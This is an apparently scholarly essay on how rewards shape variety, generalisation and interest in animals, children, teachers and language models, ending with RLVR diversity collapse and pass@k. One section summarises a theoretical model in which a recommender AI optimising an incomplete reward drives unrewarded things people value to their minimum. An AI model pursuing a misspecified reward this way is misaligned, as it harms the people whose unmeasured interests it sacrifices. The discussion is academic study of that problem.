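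Nergaard and Holth propose an alternative explanation, building on earlier work by Machado and by Lourenço Barba. Food strengthens whatever sequence the bird has just produced. Under a lag schedule, repeating that sequence earns nothing, so it weakens and the bird produces others. Each of these is strengthened by food, then weakens when repeating it earns nothing. On this account, the bird's behaviour varies even though reward strengthens only particular responses.

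The yoked control shows that missed rewards in general are not enough to produce the variety, but it doesn't show whether missed rewards for recent sequences are enough to. Yoked birds get food as often as birds on the lag schedule, but they can repeat any one sequence indefinitely and still get food some of the time, whereas the lag schedule consistently withholds food for a repeated sequence.

Nergaard and Holth also note that variety differs in some ways from other trained behaviour. Delaying the food, or giving the animal alcohol, disrupts a trained repetition but has little effect on trained variety. Animals also usually become more accurate as a reward gets near. But when Cherot, Jones and Neuringer rewarded only every fourth sequence that met a variety requirement, the animals varied less in the last two sequences than in the first two, so they got worse at what the reward required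 as it approached. This partly supports Schwartz, since the approach of a reward seems to make behaviour more repetitive even when repetition isn't rewarded.

Neuringer would expect the results with alcohol and delay, because he thinks that varying depends on a random process inside the animal and not on memory. He trained one group of rats to press LLRR and another to vary, and then forced longer and longer pauses between presses. The first group's performance got much worse when the pauses exceeded about six seconds, as expected if each press depends on remembering the last. The group trained to vary still varied well with pauses of 20 seconds.

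There seems to be no published reply to the 2020 review. *Persistence and Relapse of Reinforced Behavioral Variability* (2018), by Galizio, Frye and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment that is relevant but not decisive. The researchers put 12 pigeons on Lag 8 with four-peck sequences and two alternating key colours, then stopped the food for one colour. Variety fell with that colour but not with the other. If going without food were enough to make the birds vary, stopping it altogether should have raised variety or at least kept it high. But the mechanism that Nergaard and Holth propose needs rewards as well as their absence, so this result doesn't rule it out. Across three experiments, Galizio and colleagues found some evidence that reward had trained variety and some that withdrawing reward had induced it.

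The disagreement matters most for what a learner carries over to the next task. A learner who has acquired a general readiness to vary might also vary on that task, but one whose separate responses have merely taken turns has no obvious reason to. Neuringer's best example of a general readiness is a 1969 study by Karen Pryor and colleagues, who rewarded porpoises for movements the animals had not made before in the experiment. The porpoises eventually produced flips, turns and jumps that nobody had seen in the species. Schwartz suggested that they varied because rewards stopped for a while whenever they did nothing new, which is close to what Nergaard and Holth say about pigeons.

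Some variety can survive even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Variability, stability, and the law of effect*, Wasserman, Orr and Li (2026) rewarded pigeons for pecking five on-screen buttons in any order, which allows 5! = 120 sequences, over 250 daily sessions. The birds narrowed their choices, but according to the University of Iowa (2026), where the team works, each of the six performed all 120 sequences and none settled entirely on one. Their preferred sequences rose and fell in frequency over about 30,000 trials.

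Each button vanished once a bird had pecked it, so a bird that kept pecking could not make a mistake. Schwartz's birds, by contrast, risked a fifth peck on one key whenever they departed from a safe sequence. The difference suggests that the penalty for errors caused much of the narrowing in his experiment, as Page and Neuringer had said, although nobody has run the two tasks side by side. The result also complicates the behaviour analysts' slogan, because the birds kept a good deal of variety even though the reward did not depend on it.

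### Whether practice in varying helps with a hard task

A trainer can reward a response only after it occurs, so variety might help a learner come across a response it would otherwise rarely make. Neuringer, Deiss and Olson tested this in 2000 with rats and a difficult sequence of lever presses, RLLRL. All the rats got food whenever they produced this sequence. One group could also earn food about once a minute for sequences they had rarely used. Another group got the extra food just as often, but for any sequence, and a third got no extra food.

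The rats with no extra food rarely produced RLLRL, so they rarely ate, and they stopped pressing. The other two groups kept pressing, but only the group rewarded for variety learned the sequence. Extra food kept the rats pressing, and the variety requirement led them to produce the target sequence often enough for the food to strengthen it.

The first attempts to repeat this with people had the opposite result. Doolan and Bizo (2013), in *Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans*, asked 39 students to find the "correct" sequence of six digits using only the keys 1 and 2. The target was 211212. By the last sixth of the session, students who earned points only for the target were producing it significantly more often than students who also earned points for variety. Maes and van der Goot had found the same pattern with the same target in 2006.

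Unlike the rats, the students needed little help finding the target or staying at the task. There are 64 sequences of six digits, so a student typing at random would hit the target about six times in the session's 360 tries. Students also don't quit after a few minutes without a reward, as the rats in effect did. But a point for a different sequence would mislead a student who was trying to work out which one is correct. The extra food probably didn't mislead the rats in this way, since they had no instructions to look for a correct answer.

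Later results complicate the claim that rats and people differ. Hansson and Neuringer (2018), in *Reinforcement of variability facilitates learning in humans*, turned the task into a computer game, and students rewarded for variety were more likely than controls to learn a difficult sequence. Ribeiro (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Brasília, *Efeitos do Nível de Variabilidade Sobre a Aprendizagem de Sequências Alvo Difíceis*, gave 20 students sequences to learn that they had rarely produced beforehand. Those who varied more learned them better, whether or not the reward had required that variety.

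This last result slightly weakens the case for rewarding variety, since the benefit came from the variety itself and not from the reward. A teacher could get the same benefit another way, perhaps just by suggesting that students try something different. Rewarding variety looks most useful for learners who can't follow that suggestion or who would otherwise stop trying.

### Training a skill to carry over

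Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer made a parallel argument about generalisation in *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977). They objected that behaviour analysts treated generalisation as an automatic result of successful training. The usual procedure, which they called "train and hope", was to teach a behaviour in one setting and then check whether it appeared in others. Roughly half of the applied research on generalisation that they reviewed used this procedure. The behaviour sometimes did appear in other settings, but the procedure included no next step for when it didn't.

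"An Implicit Technology of Generalization" (Stokes and Baer, 1977) argued that trainers should plan for generalisation from the start, and it sorted existing studies by the techniques that had worked. One technique was to teach with enough examples for the behaviour to generalise. In a 1974 study, Stokes, Baer and Jackson taught four children with intellectual disabilities in an institution to wave in greeting. After training with one adult, three of the four still seldom greeted other members of staff. When a second adult joined the training, those three began greeting many staff members who had not trained them. With a single trainer, a child who greets only that person earns the same rewards as a child who greets everyone. Adding a second trainer is the simplest way to change this, because a child who greets only the first trainer then misses some rewards.

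Another technique, "train loosely", applies the same idea to all the incidental features of a lesson. A teacher who always uses the same table, words and tone of voice may be teaching the child to respond only to that combination. Stokes and Baer recommended deliberately varying such features and accepting a wider range of correct responses. The teacher can also bring features of the later setting into the lesson, for example by having a classmate sit in.

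Natural rewards solve a different problem, which is that the trainer's rewards stop when training ends. A child who learns to ask for a drink will go on getting drinks, because people usually respond to such requests, but touching a picture of a cup when told to earns nothing outside the lesson. Stokes and Baer therefore advised teaching behaviour that ordinary life will reward. Where it won't, they suggested making the trainer's rewards hard to predict, so that the child can't tell which occasions will be rewarded.

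They also proposed treating generalisation itself as a behaviour and rewarding it whenever it appeared. For example, if a child uses a new word with a stranger, someone should reward the child for it. Page and Neuringer later took the same approach to variety.

These techniques make good sense, and the greeting study is persuasive because the change came when the second trainer arrived. But the list as a whole came from sorting published work, not from experiments that compared the techniques. Studies in which nothing generalised were probably less likely to be published, and a trainer who uses several techniques at once can't tell which of them was necessary. Stokes and Baer themselves described the technology as embryonic.

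### Monkeys that learned how to learn

Striking early evidence that reward can train something general comes from *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), in which the psychologist Harry Harlow gave eight monkeys 344 problems. Each problem used a new pair of objects, such as a red cube and a blue funnel, and food was always under the same one. The objects swapped sides unpredictably, so a monkey had to choose by object, not position. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, and most of the later ones lasted six.

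On the first trial of a problem, a monkey can only guess. Only one of the two objects has food under it, so the guess reveals the answer whether it is right or wrong. The second trial therefore shows how well the monkey can use one piece of information. On the early problems, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial, and they improved slowly over many more problems. By the end of the series, they chose correctly on that trial well over nine times in ten, with objects they had never seen before that problem.

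Harlow called this learning to learn, and it is an example of positive transfer. The monkeys behaved as though they had acquired a rule: stay with the object if it had food, and otherwise switch. They did so after hundreds of rewarded successes, so a history of reward for success does not always make a learner worse at finding rules.

Harlow's results may have differed from Schwartz's because Harlow kept changing the problem. Schwartz gave his students one problem for hundreds of trials, and any sequence that worked at the start went on working. In Harlow's procedure, a preference for the red cube was useless once the red cube was gone, so only a habit that applied to every pair kept earning food.

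Varied problems can still teach a shortcut if the same one solves them all. Luchins's water-jar puzzles used different jar sizes, but one formula solved all the training puzzles, and people learned that formula. Learners pick up whatever their examples have in common, including features the trainer may not have noticed. Harlow's monkeys would presumably have done badly, at least at first, on a task in which food never appeared under the same object twice.

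### Capacities that nobody has named

In most of these successes, someone first identified a capacity and then found a way to make rewards depend on it. Page and Neuringer chose variety in the order of pecks and wrote a program to score it. Harlow's monkeys earned food for being right on the second trial, so by the end of the series the reward measured that kind of quick learning. A developer can likewise score a language model's answers for variety once variety seems worth rewarding.

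The choice of measure then decides what the learner gets better at. Researchers on variety commonly use a statistic called the U value:

U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n,

where n is the number of possible sequences and pᵢ is the share of trials on which the learner produced sequence i. A bird that only ever repeats one sequence scores 0. One that splits its trials evenly between two of 16 sequences scores 0.25, and one that uses all 16 equally scores 1. But a bird that went through the 16 in a fixed order, over and over, would also score 1. It would pass every lag schedule up to Lag 15 as well, and anyone who knew the order could predict every peck. Nergaard and Holth make the general criticism that the U value measures how evenly a learner uses the sequences and not how unpredictable the learner is.

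Neuringer trained students to type ones and zeros at random. Without feedback, their typing was easy to tell from a random series. He then gave them feedback from one statistical test of randomness, and added another each time they could pass the tests they had, until there were ten. They learned to pass all ten. They also passed some, but not all, of the tests he hadn't trained them on, so the training had generalised to some unmeasured forms of randomness. Nobody could have known which forms without running the extra tests.

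The behaviour analysts' principle is also much easier to apply after a failure than before one. If rewarded children stop asking questions of their own, a teacher applying the principle can see that the reward didn't depend on asking questions, and can start rewarding them. The principle wouldn't have helped the teacher predict this loss, because the rewards also didn't depend on the children's patience, their willingness to admit a mistake or many other things, most of which may have been safe. Stokes and Baer could tell a trainer how to make a greeting carry over to new people, but only because someone had counted how often the children greeted the rest of the staff.

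## The view that unrewarded aims lose because they compete for effort and interest

A person can neglect something without falling into a routine. Reward could therefore do harm without the repetition that Schwartz blamed, even if it can also train variety, as the behaviour analysts replied. A teacher who earns a bonus for her class's maths scores might teach maths in a new way every day and still have no time left for music. A child who wins a prize for drawing might lose interest in drawing after a single afternoon. Economists have mostly studied how a reward draws effort away from other tasks, while psychologists have studied how it can make the rewarded task itself less appealing.

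These explanations imply different outcomes when the reward stops. If the teacher neglected music only because the bonus was for maths, she should go back to it once the bonus ends. But the child's loss of interest should show when the prize is withdrawn, because the prize no longer makes up for it.

### A worker with two tasks

The standard economic model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with an argument over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up things like encouraging curiosity and improving students' speech and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so a bonus could only change how hard the worker tried. When the worker has several tasks, a bonus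 also changes which tasks get attention.

In the model, an employer values several kinds of work but can measure only some of them, often inaccurately. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measurement. In the simplest version, the worker cares about pay and total effort but not about how the effort is divided among tasks. The worker doesn't mind working up to a certain point, so will do some work even without a bonus and divide it among the tasks however the employer asks.

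Suppose a teacher willingly puts in ten units of effort for a fixed wage. She spends m units on skills that a test measures and u units on skills that it doesn't. The value to her students is √m + √u, so each extra unit on the same skills adds less than the one before. An even split gives 2.24 + 2.24, or about 4.47. If the school then pays a bonus for test results, effort on the untested skills earns her nothing extra, so she moves all ten units to the tested ones. The tested part rises from 2.24 to 3.16, which would make the bonus look successful to anyone who saw only the test results, but the total value falls from 4.47 to 3.16.

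The bonus might also make her work harder, which could offset the loss. In this example, she would have to double her effort and put 20 units into the tested skills to bring the total back to 4.47. A teacher who had been doing very little might manage that, but one who was already working hard could hardly do so.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one of the worker's tasks. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much attention the builder pays to detail. Suppose a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the builder's effort to finishing on time, and the owner gets nothing of value. Without the bonus, the owner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care,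 and the builder will provide it.

It is hard to believe that a tiny bonus would do this to a real builder, who may take some pride in careful work. Most teachers also want their students to be curious, whatever the test covers. A more general version of the model allows the tasks to compete only partly, or to help each other. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus for task 1 is

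(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra work on each task becomes more costly to the worker as they do more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing more of one task adds to the cost of extra work on the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). It equals 1 when the measure is exact.

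When the measure is exact and B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the best bonus depends on C₁₂. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the extra work. If they compete, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If doing one task makes the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, it rises to 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also increases work on the unmeasured one. In this model, the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage or an unusually large bonus, depending on how the tasks interact.

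Besides reducing the bonus, an employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and those that are hard to measure to another. For example, one teacher might teach basic skills and earn a bonus for test results, while a colleague teaches writing on a fixed salary. This works for staff, but not when students earn the reward, because they have to learn both.

### Rewards that omit something people want

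*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies similar reasoning to machines. It describes the world by a set of attributes, and a person wants as much as possible of each. A robot keeps changing the world to increase a reward that covers only some of these attributes. In the paper's example, the robot is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and the community's well-being, but they reward only revenue and engagement.

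All the attributes draw on a shared resource, such as users' limited attention. Once the robot has used up the resource, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the robot reaches a final state, every attribute the reward omits must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute.

That might not be so bad, since the lowest possible value could be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which there is no limit to the damage. Choose any level of utility for the person, however low. A robot that optimises an incomplete reward will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or below it, under these assumptions:

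- The attributes share a limit, as described above.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The reward never changes, and the robot goes on until it has as much of it as possible.

The third assumption matters a good deal. In the content example, total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement and lets the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. That is a real loss, but it can't get any larger if zero is the lowest possible value. Many unmeasured capacities have a similar floor. For example, a pigeon that always repeats one sequence can't show any less variety.

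The argument fails if there is no shared resource, because lowering one attribute then doesn't raise another. It also fails if a rewarded attribute depends on an omitted one. For example, a school rewarded only for science results would still have reason to maintain its students' reading, since they need to read the questions. We need evidence beyond the theorem to determine which case applies to schoolchildren or to a language model.

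Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss within their model. Utility may rise at first, so the person can benefit by stopping the robot early. The person can also replace the reward at regular intervals with one that covers whatever currently matters most, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough. Finally, the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, but this is difficult in practice because nobody has a full list of them.

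Designers cannot solve this problem by rewarding everything that matters, because they fail to foresee some of it and do not know how to build a reward for some of what they do foresee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this to writing a legal contract, which never covers every circumstance.

Designers can also do harm by putting too much into a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal and a small one for an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that earns it little. It therefore earns more on average by staying at the intermediate stage, and it never moves on. Similarly, a student who earned a star for every draft of an essay might have a reason not to finish it.

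### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Two large randomised trials have tested the kind of bonus that Holmstrom and Milgrom discussed, with different results.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a programme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The programme offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100 that needed help. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools whose students in grades 4 to 8 did best, or improved most, on government exams. Missing an exam counted as a very low mark, so teachers had no reason to encourage weak students to drop out. The charity also gave students its own exams, which did not affect the prizes.

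Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on how much their own students improved in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school got the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary. Students also took tests in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

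The table gives the effects after two years, in standard deviations of the students' scores. A gain of 0.1 moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without bonuses | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
| Tests that counted | +0.14 | Maths +0.27, language +0.17 |
| Tests that didn't count | About 0 | Science +0.11, social studies +0.18 |
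| Teachers' attendance | No clear change | No clear change |

The Kenyan teachers seem to have responded mainly to the details of the prize formula. Their schools' scores on the formula rose by 0.22 standard deviations, more than exam marks did, and about two-thirds of this rise came from more students sitting the exams. This was an easy way to raise the score, because an average student who sat the exams counted for about 25 marks more than one who stayed away, whereas the programme raised the marks of those who sat them by less than two. Teachers also held more exam preparation sessions but set no more homework. Students improved more on multiple-choice questions than on others, perhaps because they had learned not to leave blanks. The gain on the formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended.

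This looks like teaching to the test, but it doesn't quite fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which exam preparation would have taken effort away from other teaching. Results on the charity's own exams should then have fallen, but they stayed about the same. The contrast between the two sets of exams is also uncertain, because the difference between the estimated effects was not statistically significant.

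In India the gains were much broader. Students did better on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and on questions that had never appeared in earlier tests. The improvement in science and social studies seems to have come from better maths and, especially, better language. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for each student's progress in those two subjects, being in a school with bonuses made almost no further difference. Children who read better can presumably learn more from a science lesson, so the gains carried over without the deliberate planning that Stokes and Baer recommended. This part of the analysis is correlational, so it is less secure than the randomised comparison.

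Muralidharan and Sundararaman also note that teachers in India had room to increase their effort. An earlier national study had found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. They could therefore work more on maths without working less on science. But this can't explain why the two trials differ, since about a fifth of the Kenyan teachers were absent too.

The formulas are a more likely explanation. The Indian schools earned money for each percentage point of improvement, and a missing student lowered the average only slightly, so teachers gained little by getting more students to sit the tests. Bonuses for individual teachers may also have helped. After two years they had raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses, and the Kenyan prizes were all school-wide. Glewwe and colleagues thought it was too early to tell which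 differences mattered. Two American trials from about the same time, in New York and Tennessee, found that bonuses had no effect on learning.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no evidence of adverse consequences, and they looked for more of them than most researchers do. But the opponents of bonuses were worried about curiosity and creative thinking, which neither trial tested. The results are good evidence against the idea that rewarding some school subjects must damage the others, but much weaker evidence about whether students kept asking questions of their own.

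### Children who lost interest in drawing

In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment at a Stanford University nursery school. They chose 51 children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. An experimenter promised 18 of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing some pictures. Another 18 got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing. The other 15 drew and got no certificate.

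One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, and observers recorded how much time each child spent with them. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing. Those who got it as a surprise spent 18.1%, and those who got nothing spent 16.7%.

The harm came from drawing in order to get the certificate, not from the certificate itself. Lepper and his colleagues called this the overjustification effect. A child who already enjoys drawing and then draws for a certificate may conclude that they drew because of the certificate, and see less point in drawing without one. Competition for effort can't explain the result, because by then no other activity carried a reward. Nor can the kind of repetition Schwartz described, because the children had drawn for only about six minutes.

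Nobody had shown that the certificate made the children draw more, so a behaviour analyst could fairly object that it wasn't a reinforcer by the textbook definition. But later experiments with repeated rewards that did depend on the activity produced the same kind of decline, so the objection doesn't rule out the effect.

### Which rewards reduce interest

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people do it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity (*Beyond Reinforcement*, 2019). In 1971, Edward Deci found that paying college students could reduce their intrinsic motivation for an interesting activity. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) later combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*.

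Some of the experiments measured interest by recording whether people continued the activity when they were free to do something else, and others by asking people how interesting they found it. The table shows the difference in interest, in standard deviations, between people who had received each kind of reward and people who had not.

| Reward | Free choice of the activity | Self-reported interest |
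|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect size of −0.40 means that the average person with a reward scores lower than about 66% of the people without one. The effects on self-reports were much smaller. Material rewards tended to harm children more than college students, and praise helped children less.

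Deci and colleagues explain this pattern by what the reward means to the person. A reward can feel like an attempt at control, which reduces interest, or like news that the person is good at something, which increases it. Praise usually works in the second way, but its effect depends on the wording. In a 1982 study by Richard Ryan, one of those colleagues, some participants heard "Excellent, you should keep up the good work", while others learned only that they had scored well above average. Those who heard the "should" were less intrinsically motivated afterwards.

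Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a more favourable conclusion in 1994. In 96 studies, they found that rewards did not reduce interest overall, and that harm appeared mainly when people expected a material reward simply for doing a task. Part of the disagreement was about boring tasks, which Deci and colleagues left out of their main analysis. That was reasonable, because a reward can't destroy interest that was never there, but boring tasks matter a lot in deciding whether schools should use rewards.

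In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analysed 145 studies and separated boring tasks from interesting ones. After rewards for boring tasks, people chose to spend more time on them. With interesting tasks, a promised material reward reduced the time people chose to spend on them if the reward depended only loosely on how well they did. When people had to reach a definite standard, the reward usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

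By this point the two sides agreed that praise usually increases interest and that surprise rewards do no harm. Both also found that if you promise people a material reward just for doing something they already enjoy, they tend to choose it less afterwards. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well, where the answer depends heavily on how the analyst groups the studies. Lepper's position is fairly moderate. *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, a journalist's account of his work, advises asking first whether intrinsic motivation matters for the task at all, which it probably doesn't for taking out the rubbish.

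Later work has made the effect look narrower. Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) combined 183 studies of how motivation relates to performance. Intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people were also working for incentives, so the two can coexist. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern, since quantity is usually easier to measure. But many of the studies were correlational, so they can't show that incentives reduced quality.

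Levy, DeLeon and colleagues (2017) found 65 datasets on people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, whose teachers and therapists often use rewards. Each dataset recorded a behaviour before and after a period of reward. On average the behaviour did not change, and it was as likely to increase as to decrease. Decreases were somewhat more common when the person had already been doing the behaviour often, as the overjustification hypothesis predicts.

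Some evidence also casts doubt on whether free choice measures interest at all. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky (2017) followed people's choices for longer after temporary payments ended. People did less of the paid task at first, but they soon returned to their original level or above it. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people wanted a break and had not lost interest. Researchers who test people only in the first few minutes after the reward stops could easily mistake one for the other. The need for a break can't fully explain the decline, though, because the nursery-school children were still drawing less a week or more later, and they are very unlikely to have needed that long a rest after six minutes with the pens.

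## Whether rewarded learners lose capacities or stop showing them

The nursery-school children who drew less after earning a certificate could still draw. In other cases it is harder to tell whether a learner has lost an ability or stopped using it. A student who repeats one sequence of key presses for an hour may be unable to think of others or may see no reason to try them, and the record of presses looks the same either way. The difference affects the remedy, because an unused ability may return as soon as the circumstances change, without the new teaching that a lost one needs.

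### Animals that did better without the reward

In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge* (2019), Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues trained 14 mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and not to lick after another. During training, the researchers sometimes took the tube away for 20 to 40 trials and recorded whether the mice licked anyway. The table shows how often the mice licked between trials 1,500 and 2,000.

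| | After the rewarded tone | After the other tone |
|---|---|---|
| Tube present | 96% | 81% |
| Tube absent | 93% | 19% |

The mice seemed barely able to tell the tones apart when water was available. Without it they performed like experts, but they went back to licking after both tones when the water tube returned. Seven mice followed for longer reached expert level in the tests without water after about 1,800 trials, but with water only after about 4,700. The mice also differed much less from one another without water, so some of the apparently slow learners had learned about as fast as the rest.

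The mice may have licked simply because they saw the tube. A control experiment tested this by training other mice to press a lever, with the tube appearing only briefly to deliver the water. These mice pressed after the wrong tone 80% of the time when water was available and about 38% when it wasn't. Rats with a food cup that never moved showed a similar pattern, as did two ferrets.

Reward was still necessary for the learning. In the first 500 trials the mice couldn't distinguish the tones with or without the tube, so the rewarded trials must have taught them the difference, even though they didn't show it while rewards were available. Kuchibhotla and colleagues reproduced the results with a computer model in which rewards change what the animal has learned, while the availability of reward changes only how strongly that learning holds back a response. They also calculated that licking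 after every tone earned the most water early in training, so a mouse that licks too often may be behaving sensibly.

The water depended on responding to the right tone, so this capacity was not fully unmeasured. The experiment shows that a test with rewards on offer can badly underestimate what a learner knows, but not that a pigeon with one favourite sequence can still produce the other 69. *Slow or sudden*, a later review from the same group, points out that researchers on fear learning normally test animals without the shock, while researchers on reward learning rarely test them without the reward. Schwartz made such a comparison with his students and found that the interference with rule discovery persisted after the reward contingencies had stopped, so removing the reward doesn't always restore a capacity that seems to be missing.

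Language models receive no rewards during a test, so the presence of a reward can't be what hides an ability. But a test can still miss an ability if the model produces a correct solution only rarely, which might be once in a thousand tries.

### How a rewarded answer can become rarer

Suppose a model answers a question with correct answer A 80% of the time, a different correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.90.

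The model computes the probabilities from a score for each answer, called a logit. An answer with a higher logit has a higher probability, and the probabilities always add up to 1. The basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes the logits in the direction that increases the average reward. With a step size of 1, the expected change in an answer's logit is

probability × (reward − average reward).

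| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reward minus average | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Change in logit | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Probability after | 0.818 | 0.095 | 0.086 |

B becomes rarer even though it earns the full reward every time the model produces it. Its logit rises, but A comes up eight times as often, so A's logit rises eight times as much and A starts the next step further ahead. If training continues until only 1% of answers are wrong, A has about 95% of the probability and B about 4%. The narrowing then slows, because when nearly every answer is right, a right answer earns barely more than the average reward.

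Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle. It requires only a reward that treats A and B alike and a learner that practises what it already does most, so it can occur without hunger, boredom or any belief about the task. The example leaves out an important feature of real models, which is that the same parameters produce both answers. If A and B are similar, training on A may therefore make B more likely too.

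In this example, the model lost some variety on a problem it could still solve. Its chance of being right rose from 0.90 to about 0.914, so pass@k rose at every k. The model would lose the ability to solve the problem only if all of its correct answers became rare, and the cycle between A and B can't cause that by itself.

### The finding that trained models solve fewer problems

*DeepSeekMath* had reported that, in one model, reinforcement learning helped less as the number of tries grew. Yue and colleagues later made the general claim that RLVR raises pass@1 but leaves a model below its base model at large k. They compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In mathematics they mainly used three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The trained models did better with one try, but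 the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO and followed its progress. These are its results on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

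| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by only about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The choice of algorithm also made some difference. When GRPO scored 68.3%, three of the other five algorithms scored between 69.2% and 69.7%, which is no worse than the base model. So the finding holds better for long training than for short training, at least on this set.

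The trained models mostly solved a subset of the problems the base models could solve. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not, and failed to solve four that the base model did.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways to recover the missing problems. They raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, to match the base model's level of randomness. If training had only made the model too consistent, this should have restored its coverage. Coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. Drawing 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little, although that run was shorter.

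A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is meant to protect unmeasured capacities, left pass@1 about the same here but made pass@128 much lower than it was without the penalty. The penalty was small (β = 0.001), and other researchers have had better results with a larger one.

From these results, Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. They supported this by showing that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every k. They suggested that a model that samples only its own answers rarely finds new ways of reasoning. They left open whether much more training could change this.

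### Training that continues after the benefit has gone

Yuan and colleagues offer an explanation of why pass@k falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the whole set 20 times and drawing eight answers to each problem on each pass. Suppose one of the eight is right. If the model's true success rate is 1/8, its chance of solving the problem within 256 tries is

1 − (7/8)^256,

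which falls short of 1 by about 1.4 × 10^−15. Training on this problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise pass@256 by any noticeable amount. Yuan and colleagues call further training of this kind overtraining. On their account, nearly all the updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining as far as pass@256 is concerned, because they come from problems on which the model has already succeeded at least once.

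The argument assumes that the success rate measured over eight tries is the true rate, but eight tries give only a rough estimate. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will occasionally succeed within eight tries, even though its pass@256 on that problem is only about 23%. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight tries about two-thirds of the time, even though it would almost certainly succeed within 256. One success in eight is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a problem has little room to improve at k = 256.

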